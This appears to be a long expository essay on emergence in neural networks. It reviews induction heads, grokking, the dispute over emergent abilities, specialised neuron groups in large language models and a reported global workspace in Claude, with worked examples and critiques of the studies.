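Training has to bring the product ab from near 0 to 1. With small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If the weights start out equal, their product p = ab follows

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

When p is tiny, it grows slowly because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Growth speeds up as p rises and slows again as p approaches 1. The table shows how long this takes from three starting points.

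| Starting value of both weights | Time until ab reaches 10 per cent | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 updates. From a starting value of 0.01, the first 3,500 updates lower the loss only from 0.5 to 0.405, and the next 2,200 lower it to 0.005. With a smaller starting value, the slow phase takes longer, but the fast phase still takes 2,200 updates.

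The data, the loss and the learning rate stay the same throughout, so a sudden change needs no driving force. A network with a single weight, starting at 0.01, reaches 10 per cent after only 0.1 units and then takes 2.2 units to reach 90 per cent, the same as the network with two weights. The second weight therefore only lengthens the wait before the rise. The closest parallel in physics is a fluid already heated past its threshold, in which a small disturbance takes a while to become visible.

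Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the equations for networks with many layers but no activation function. They found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss. A network learning several things can go through a series of such drops. Suppose a second pair of weights also starts at 0.01 but should output only a quarter of its input. It reaches 10 per cent of its final value after 11.3 units, long after the first pair has finished. Theorists call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle* dynamics, because training passes near one saddle of the loss after another. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have not fully established how it relates to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

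### Induction heads

The pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences appears suddenly during training in real language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues call the second head an *induction head* in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It can continue a repeated sequence even when the sequence is random, so it does not rely on a memorised list of common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured *in-context learning*, which here means how much earlier text helps a model predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability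 at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a bump there. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with these changes.

Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and the models became worse at predicting that "Potter". A model that had started to copy earlier sequences would make this mistake.

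Two changes at the same point in training might have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. A one-layer transformer can't normally form an induction head, because it has no earlier layer to mark each position with the previous token. They changed the design so each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

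The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers did not run ablations on them. They did find individual heads in a model with 13 billion weights that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. One of them matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. If such heads support most uses of context, their formation comes close to a new general organisation. But *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work which found that a different set of heads learns tasks from worked examples in the prompt. Induction heads are therefore better described as a new circuit with unusually wide use.

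### What sets their timing

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different settings and found a formula for the number of updates before induction heads start to form:

updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 passages, it gives about 780 updates, by which point the model has processed nearly nine times as much text. Predicted and observed amounts of text correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size had no significant effect on the timing.

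The text itself matters more. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often a token reappeared within a passage and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough. When 10 per cent of tokens were such reappearances, the fitted boundary was a reliability of about 37 per cent, and when only 1 per cent were, it was about 89 per cent. Models trained on ordinary text in passages of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads.

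Induction heads thus have thresholds that resemble those set by a control parameter, but the thresholds are in how much the text repeats and how long the passages are. The only clear threshold in size is that a standard model needs a second layer, and today's language models have dozens of layers.

A burst of special training examples does not explain the sudden formation of induction heads either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the examples that contributed most to these heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later stages were also effective when the researchers moved them into the period when the heads formed, and the heads kept developing even when they masked 95 per cent of the examples in that period. As in the two-weight network, the change was abrupt even though the input was steady.

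The change can also involve very few variables. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a small model to 19 effective parameters, three of which made up the induction head. The head formed slightly faster when only those three could change. They provide the kind of short description that the physicists' notion of emergence requires, but larger models are harder to describe so briefly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and only their combined effect rose sharply.

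### Grokking

In the cases so far, a network gets better at its training task. *Grokking* is an improvement on examples outside the training set that comes long after the network has mastered the training examples.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

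Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes turning around a circle. For a pair a and b, it gives each candidate answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less for every other candidate. A single value of k, called a frequency, separates the candidates poorly. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4.

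Ablation supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else lowered its loss by 70 per cent. The researchers could then go back to earlier copies of the network and check how much of its performance depended on the five frequencies. They found three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400, when the network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
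- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400, when the new method gradually took over on the training pairs while the test results barely changed.
- **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test score shot up.

The score therefore jumped after most of the new circuit had formed. Anyone who watched only the score would have dated the change thousands of passes too late.

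The network grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a rule that favours simpler solutions). This gives some support to Caraffa's view that dissipation helps create order in networks, but ordinary optimisation explains it too. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so it is the better solution once training penalises large weights. According to Barez and colleagues, other researchers used this explanation to predict "ungrokking", and then found it. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples.

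Chance also affects how the circular code forms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the code's formation to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network that happen to start with favourable weights come to dominate. The arithmetic of the task makes a circle useful, and the starting weights help determine which frequencies the network uses.

Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed the finished circuit to define their measures. Barez and colleagues also warn that the numbers from grokking may not carry over to language models, which train on far more data, with different weight decay and fewer repetitions of each example. The circuit is new, but it serves a single task and is not a new general organisation.

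### Grammar in a masked language model

Language models sometimes show a similar delay between an internal change and the ability that depends on it. BERT is a *masked* language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT and checked whether the attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object.

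The heads specialised in this way abruptly, whereas the circuit for clock addition grew slowly. The change came during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differed in one detail. Both rises still appeared when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting right answers.

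Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent this specialisation by adding a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically related words. When they kept the penalty throughout training, the sudden gain in grammar never happened. This is good evidence that the heads matter, although a comparison with an equally strong penalty on attention between unrelated words would strengthen it.

When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the model did better for a while than one trained normally, but the advantage faded with longer training. The grammatical heads apparently compete with another strategy, which BERT adopts at around step 6,000 when the penalty suppresses those heads. Removing the penalty during that switch gave the worst results. So the order in which a network develops its parts can affect how well it works later, even with the same design and data.

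### Chance and the moment an ability appears

Most of these studies trained only a few copies of each model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Copies of the same size differed in their *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The researchers gave each copy simple tasks, such as completing the second run of a repeated string, and looked for the first version saved during training whose top prediction was right.

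Abilities appeared at different times in different copies, and some small models never learned to repeat the string. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer typically jumped between one saved version of a model and the next. These versions were 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

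The jumps coincided with new attention patterns. To test whether these patterns caused the jumps, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy without the ability and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next copy. This recovered most of the gain, so the rest of the network was nearly ready but lacked a way to find the right words. One weakness is that the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used for the test. Yet in the largest model, the sets of heads chosen using different prompts for the repetition task overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would.

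These results seem to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that size does not affect when induction heads form. However, Aoyama and colleagues measured where heads direct their attention, while Baherwani and colleagues measured whether the model's first choice was right. Larger models might form the heads at the same time as smaller ones but learn to use them well sooner. It is also uncertain how much copies of the same model vary. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages in different training runs, though a few runs differed substantially.

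### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claim about jumps in ability as models grow comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper mainly by researchers at Google. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and held that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One example was adding three-digit numbers, which models did poorly until they reached a certain size. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an account of the debate over this claim.

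In 2023, researchers at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how people score the tests. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all n digits right with probability qⁿ.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Three digits all right | Ten digits all right |
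|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 34 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 73 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 97 per cent | 90 per cent |

As models grow, the values in the first column could rise steadily while those in the last stay near zero and then rise sharply. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for addition problems, the jump in scores disappeared. A score can therefore jump suddenly even when the model improves gradually.

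The science committee of the US House of Representatives concluded from this that the earlier paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But the Google researchers had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. CSET points out that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice, since a nearly correct sum is of little use. The Stanford researchers found their smooth measures only after the jumps had appeared.

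How models are scored doesn't explain every abrupt change. Barez and colleagues point to sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. These show that a network can change abruptly as it trains, but not whether larger models differ abruptly from smaller ones.

Some researchers tie the threshold to a model's loss instead of its size. On this view, a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly gain an ability at the same loss. Size would then matter mainly because it helps a model reach a low loss.

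Barez and colleagues describe a method for forecasting some jumps. Researchers give small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models than usual. They measure how far the jump moves with different amounts of extra training, and can then predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability.

### Success and failure at the same size

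Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that differs from those of both sides of the dispute. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did well and one that failed. The share that did well grew gradually with size, except at the smallest sizes.

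A gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sharp jump. Suppose that five sizes of model have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning a task. If a company trains one model of each size, there is a 57 per cent chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed. The apparent threshold could fall in any of the four gaps, and it might fall in a different one if the company trained a second series.

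Zhao and colleagues checked that the scoring did not create the two groups. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit of the answer, and the groups remained. There was also a real but low threshold in size. One-layer networks always failed at the longer sums, however wide they were, while successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. When the researchers varied the width instead, successful runs appeared at two heads per layer. Most networks started to succeed only at larger sizes.

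The researchers then turned to Qwen2.5, a family of language models. Training many models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights and continued training, with 80 random starts. Multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the training data. The models with 0.5 billion weights split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above that level. Most of this difference is in whether a model answers in the required format, a modest ability.

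Across the 80 copies, ordinary training loss formed one smooth group, but loss on the multiple-choice questions formed several. Networks with similar overall loss can therefore differ in what they have learned, so a threshold in overall loss is unlikely to determine exactly when each ability appears.

Another experiment tested which of two rules networks learn for turning statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb, but a network could instead learn to move the first one. Both rules fit all the training examples of questions, but they give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that can fly does move". Most networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent on such sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0 because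 they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

This comes close to the test proposed earlier, in which networks with the same design and data start from different weights. The path of training helped determine which way of processing sentences each network learned. But there were only two possible rules, both consistent with the data, much as a convection roll can turn in either direction.

### Whether size makes new order likelier

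For several simple abilities, larger networks succeed more often and sooner. This supports a weak version of the fourth premise, but there are several ways to make a network larger, and they can have opposite effects. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a puzzle in which each output depends on three of 16 input bits. More attention heads helped, possibly because each head searches for the right pattern separately. More layers made things worse. A one-layer network solved the puzzle reliably, while networks with 8 or 12 layers had not solved it after 10,000 steps.

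In a second task, the networks predicted the next state of a row of coloured cells, where each cell's next state depends on three neighbouring cells. More layers helped, but longer rows made the task harder. With 512 cells, no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the networks learned almost at once. So a network can be large enough to carry out a computation and still be very unlikely to learn it. Zhao and colleagues also found a counting task in which wider networks did worse on average over some range of widths.

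Extremely wide networks may even reorganise less. Under certain ways of scaling the weights, each weight in a very wide network needs to move so little that the network's internal features hardly change. Theorists call this the "lazy" regime. A network outside this regime learns new features. According to Huang and Deng, whether there is a sharp transition between the two depends on the model, and they treat phase transitions in deep learning mainly as an analogy.

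These experiments all tested single abilities or circuits, mostly in networks thousands of times smaller than today's largest models. To support the stronger version of the premise, researchers would need to find a division of labour that serves many tasks and appears only in models above a certain size. They would also need to train several models both above and below that size, since a single pair could differ by chance.

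## Specialised groups of neurons in language models

At least six large language models divide the work of many tasks among specialised groups of neurons (individual units in a transformer's MLPs). In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons these models rely on in 46 tasks and found groups that resemble the specialised networks of the human brain.

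The researchers sorted the tasks into four domains, each of which depends on a different network in the brain. Eight tasks test language, such as matching a verb to its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from four families. None of them uses a mixture of experts, so their designers had not split the MLPs into parts that could specialise.

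### How attribution patching works

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The direct way to test a neuron is to replace its activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second and measure how much the preference for "are" shrinks. The six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, so testing every neuron this way would take more than a million runs in each model for every pair of prompts.

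*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. They then calculate how much the preference for the right answer would change if each activation rose slightly. This is a gradient, and a single backward calculation gives it for every neuron. Each neuron's score is

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

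Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores 0 if its activation has no effect on the verb or is the same for both prompts. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons.

They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of top neurons the tasks share, divided by the number that belong to either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each task has 1,000 top neurons out of a million, these averages correspond to about 229 and 58 shared neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about one.

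The scores assume that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which is only roughly true, so the researchers also ran ablations. While a model worked on one task, they set the top neurons for another task to the values they would have had on the alternative prompt. A pair of prompts counted as correct only if the model preferred the right answer on both, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

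| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 per cent | 3.1 per cent | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
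| Social reasoning | 8.6 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If all four domains counted equally, the overlap within a domain would be about 11 per cent and the loss of accuracy about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference in the ablation results was not statistically significant.

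Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although many language neurons are also in the early layers.

### Controls and limits

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so they could share neurons without sharing any reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, and scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the match expected by chance. The grouping based on neurons scored 0.78, and the best of four groupings based on meaning scored 0.39. Meaning still explains part of the result, because the estimated effect of belonging to the same domain was 0.38 after the researchers controlled for shared vocabulary, but only 0.14 after they controlled for the similarity of whole sentences.

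Another control used GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights. It scored 77 per cent on the language tasks but between 3 and 9 per cent in the other domains, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons split only into language and everything else. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer division depends on being able to solve the tasks. The comparison gives limited support for this, because attribution patching has little to trace when a model hardly reacts to the difference between two prompts. GPT-2 also differs from the six models in size and training.

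The choice of threshold matters more. Widening the selection from the top 0.05 per cent of neurons to the top 5 per cent raised the overlap across domains from 2.4 to 10.2 per cent, but the overlap within domains only from 12.8 to 14.1 per cent. In one model, ablating the top 5 per cent lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points outside it. So only the most important neurons are clearly specialised, and those with smaller effects are shared much more widely.

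The size of the ablation effect also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and setting those to zero can damage a model whatever it is doing (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). Values from a real prompt avoid this problem, but those from the alternative prompt also push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average values instead, the loss within formal reasoning in one model fell from 32.9 points to 8.0. The figure of 25.9 points therefore measures how strongly these neurons can push a model towards the wrong answer, which is more than the model would lose without them.

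Even two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons. The researchers took the four domains from neuroscience and set the grouping program to produce four groups, so another set of categories might fit as well or better. Many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner. Some tasks are nearly identical, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share one template. Models also learn from different kinds of text, such as novels, mathematics and code, so neurons that appear to specialise in a kind of thinking might instead specialise in a kind of text.

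Hanna and colleagues got a more mixed result in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between components such as attention heads, that kept 85 per cent of the model's performance when everything outside it received activity from an altered prompt. Five language tasks tested grammar, word forms and word categories, and five other tasks tested abilities such as keeping track of objects or recalling capitals. The median overlap between the circuits for two language tasks was 15 per cent, only slightly more than the 11 per cent between those for a language task and one of the others. Yet one task's circuit worked better on another task of the same type than on a task of the other type.

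The two studies may be compatible. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found contained about 0.7 to 3 per cent of a model's connections on average, and the division that Han and colleagues found weakens when they include more neurons. Han and colleagues also studied larger models.

### Interference or early accident

Han and colleagues suggest that specialised groups form because they prevent tasks from interfering with each other. Suppose two tasks share one weight, w, and the loss is (w − 1)² for task A and (w + 1)² for task B. At w = 0, both losses are 1. One step of gradient descent on task A, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves w to 0.2. This lowers A's loss to 0.64 but raises B's to 1.44. If training alternates between the tasks, w stays near 0 and the network learns neither. With a separate weight for each task, both losses can reach zero.

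If both tasks needed w = 1, sharing would help, because every step on one would also improve the other. The interference account therefore predicts shared neurons for tasks that need the same computation and separate neurons for tasks that conflict. The finished models fit this prediction, but Han and colleagues did not vary how much the tasks conflict, so they have not shown that interference caused the division. Their results count against an older idea about brains, that specialisation exists to save energy by keeping most neurons inactive. A language model's loss does not penalise active neurons, so specialisation can evidently form without that pressure.

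The six models are largely similar in which tasks share neurons. For any two of them, the same pair of tasks shared more neurons in roughly 85 per cent of comparisons between two pairs. This is evidence against the view that accidents early in training determine which tasks end up together and later training only reinforces the result, because separately trained models should then divide their work differently. Chance must still determine which particular neurons do what, since the units in a layer are interchangeable.

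A group of neurons can also take on a stable function before the individual neurons in it do. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) sorted the MLP neurons of two older transformers into 16 groups, or "experts", per layer. The experts' functions had largely stabilised after about 15 per cent of the training steps, while those of single neurons took about 75 per cent.

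### The first training steps

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a language model with 410 million weights from scratch and ran attribution patching after every update to see how the division begins. For each of 14 tasks, they kept the top 983 neurons, which is 1 per cent of the total.

Some overlap existed before the first training update. Two tasks about matching "this" or "those" to a noun, one with regular plurals ("boys") and one with irregular plurals ("axes"), shared about 150 of their 983 top neurons, whereas chance would give about 10. A third task, which added an adjective before the noun, as in "these bad dishes", shared only about 28 with each of the others.

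The overlap between the first two tasks then grew in two jumps. It stayed at about 15 per cent for 17 updates, rose by 7 points at the next one or two, and rose by another 15 points around update 80, to more than half. A second training run had similar jumps at slightly different times. All this happened within the first 0.1 per cent of a full training run. The group's membership kept changing. Of the 2,303 neurons that were ever in the shared set, only 165 belonged to it both after the first jump and after the second.

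The overlap in neurons grew only among language tasks, which were also the only tasks the model was learning. The physical tasks shared hardly more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains, apart from a brief rise in overlap between two of them.

Li and Li argue that the division cannot have originated as a way to avoid interference, because part of it exists before any learning. They also looked for signs of conflict between the tasks' gradients during the jumps, and found them in only one of the two runs. They accept a weak version of the early-accident idea, in which chance affects when the jumps happen and which neurons are chosen, but not which tasks belong together.

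However, the early overlap is a poor guide to the four domains. All three tasks test the same rule of grammar, yet the one with an adjective overlaps little with the other two at first. The way the prompts end may be part of the reason. In the first two tasks, the last word before the answer differs between the two versions of a prompt ("that" or "those"). With an adjective, it is the same in both ("bad"), so a neuron that responds only to the latest word would respond the same way to both. In models of this family, the first layer's MLP receives only the latest token as input, and Li and Li found that the adjective task had no scoring neurons in that layer. But they also report that inserting a random word before the noun did not have the same effect, and they do not resolve the contradiction.

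Even if the prompts produce much of the early overlap, interference could still explain why training keeps some groups apart and merges others. Two runs of one small model are not enough to show whether it does, especially since most of the detailed results concern one grammatical construction. A more direct test would be to train models on the same tasks while varying how much the tasks conflict. If interference causes the division, more conflict should produce more separate groups.

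### When researchers impose competition or distance

Engineers can also create pressure to specialise. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 units into four groups in small networks that classify photographs. For each image, they set all but the most active group to zero. Two extra terms in the loss rewarded a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the groups overall. Neither term used information about what the images showed.

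The groups nevertheless specialised in kinds of image, such as dogs or vehicles. Knowing which group won gave 47 per cent of the maximum information that four groups could carry about an image's class. The figure was 3 per cent when the researchers divided an ordinary network's layer in the same way. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with competition and 58.8 per cent without it.

The ordinary network differs less from the one with competition than these figures suggest. Its groups have arbitrary boundaries, so the figures would miss specialised neurons scattered across the layer. The two networks were also closer under ablation. With competition, removing a group lowered accuracy by 22 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11 points on the rest. In the ordinary network the losses were 32 and 22 points, a nearly identical gap. Competition made a clearer difference in the next layer, where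 the gap was 18 points with it and 7 without.

These networks also allow a rough test of how much chance affects the grouping. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four and eight groups and checked how often two classes that shared a group in the four-group network also shared one in the eight-group network. This happened 28 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent expected from random assignment and about 48 per cent if the eight groups were exact halves of the original four. So both the images and chance differences between training runs influence which classes end up together.

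Penalising long connections produces a different kind of organisation. Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes a recurrent network in which Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues at Cambridge gave each unit a position in a virtual space and made distant units harder to connect. The network had to combine several pieces of information to solve a simplified maze task. Like brains, it developed hubs, which are highly connected units that pass information across the network. Many units responded to a mixture of things, such as several locations in the maze, although the researchers had expected each unit to represent just one.

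Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, give details of the method. They place 100 units on a grid of 5 × 5 × 4 and add a cost to the loss for every connection:

cost = size of the weight × distance × communicability

Communicability measures how easily signals can travel between two units by all available routes. For two connections with the same communicability and a weight of 0.5, the relative penalties are 0.5 if the connection joins neighbours and 3.2 if it joins opposite corners of the grid. Networks trained with this penalty divided into tightly connected groups more strongly than networks with a penalty on the weights alone, although both became more divided during training. The same happened in networks that learned to recognise spoken digits using units that send brief pulses, as biological neurons do.

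Nobody specified the hubs or the groups, but a designer who penalises long connections more than short ones can expect neighbours to connect. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that, in similar networks that use the real layout of brain regions, geometry shaped the network first and lost some of its influence as the network learned its task.

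Standard transformers have no such distances, and the groups Han and colleagues found are different. Liu, Khona and colleagues distinguish *functional* modules, whose neurons are active in the same tasks, from *anatomical* modules, whose neurons are also close together and strongly connected. They note that recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared parts can develop functional modules without anatomical ones. Han and colleagues' evidence also concerns which neurons matter for which tasks, and they did not measure whether neurons in a group connect mainly to each other.

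### How large a change this is

Of the four grades of change, the division in the six large models comes closest to a new general organisation. It affects dozens of tasks, recurs across four model families and is supported by a causal test, and no designer specified it. But finding shared neurons shows only where a model processes a task, not how. Two arithmetic tasks might use the same neurons because both carry digits in the same way, or because both need to represent numbers. Ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations, but editing the contents of the shared neurons could.

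It is also unclear when the division forms, because Han and colleagues studied only finished models. Most of the growth that Li and Li observed is within one grammatical construction, so it amounts to a new circuit at most. They also cite preliminary evidence from other models in the same family that physical-reasoning tasks form a group at 2.8 billion weights but not at 1.4 billion. The argument's fourth premise requires a threshold of this kind, but the evidence so far comes from a single model of each size, and Li and Li have not yet reported measurements from their own experiments at the larger size.

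## A shared workspace and symbol-like codes in language models

Specialised groups of neurons can do more together if they can exchange results. One group might detect that a question concerns France, and others might use that result to find the country's capital, currency or language. The network could send the result to each group by a separate route, or write it once to a common store, in a form they can all read. If many tasks depended on this store, it would give the network a new general organisation.

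In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that the company's Claude models have something like a shared workspace. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), it emerged during training without anyone designing it. It is the strongest candidate for an unplanned processing architecture in a large network.

### Global workspace theory

The researchers took the idea from Bernard Baars's 1988 theory of human consciousness. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory and compares it with the new results. The theory treats the brain as a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel, largely in isolation and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious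 when it enters the *global workspace*, a shared channel of limited capacity that broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it or reason with it. Entry is abrupt. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, the brain's response either spreads widely and lasts or quickly dies away. Neuroscientists call the sudden spread *ignition*.

"Conscious" here means only that information is available for report and reasoning. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether a language model feels anything.

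### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put a conscious thought into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They call their method the *Jacobian lens*.

The method starts with the residual stream at one layer, ℓ, and one position in a text, t. The researchers calculate how much a tiny change in each number there would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. Mathematicians call such a table of rates a Jacobian. The researchers then average the tables over many positions and 1,000 passages of text:

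J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h is the residual stream. A pattern might promote a word in one passage for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging removes most of these effects and keeps the pattern's general tendency to promote the word.

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, which estimates its usual effect on the final layer. They then apply the model's own last steps:

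lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step rescales the vector, W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of words.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the final layer scores "ant" by the first and "spider" by the second. An activation in a middle layer is (1, 0.5). On average, increasing the first number in that layer by 1 adds 0.5 to the first number and 2 to the second in the final layer, while increasing the second by 1 adds 1 to the second only. The estimated final vector is then (0.5, 2.5). Without the rescaling, "spider" gets 88 per cent and "ant" 12 per cent. An older method, the *logit lens*, skips the Jacobian and applies W_U directly to the middle-layer activation, so it would rank "ant" first.

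The words on the list often appear in neither the text nor the model's next output. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, but the model outputs only "8".

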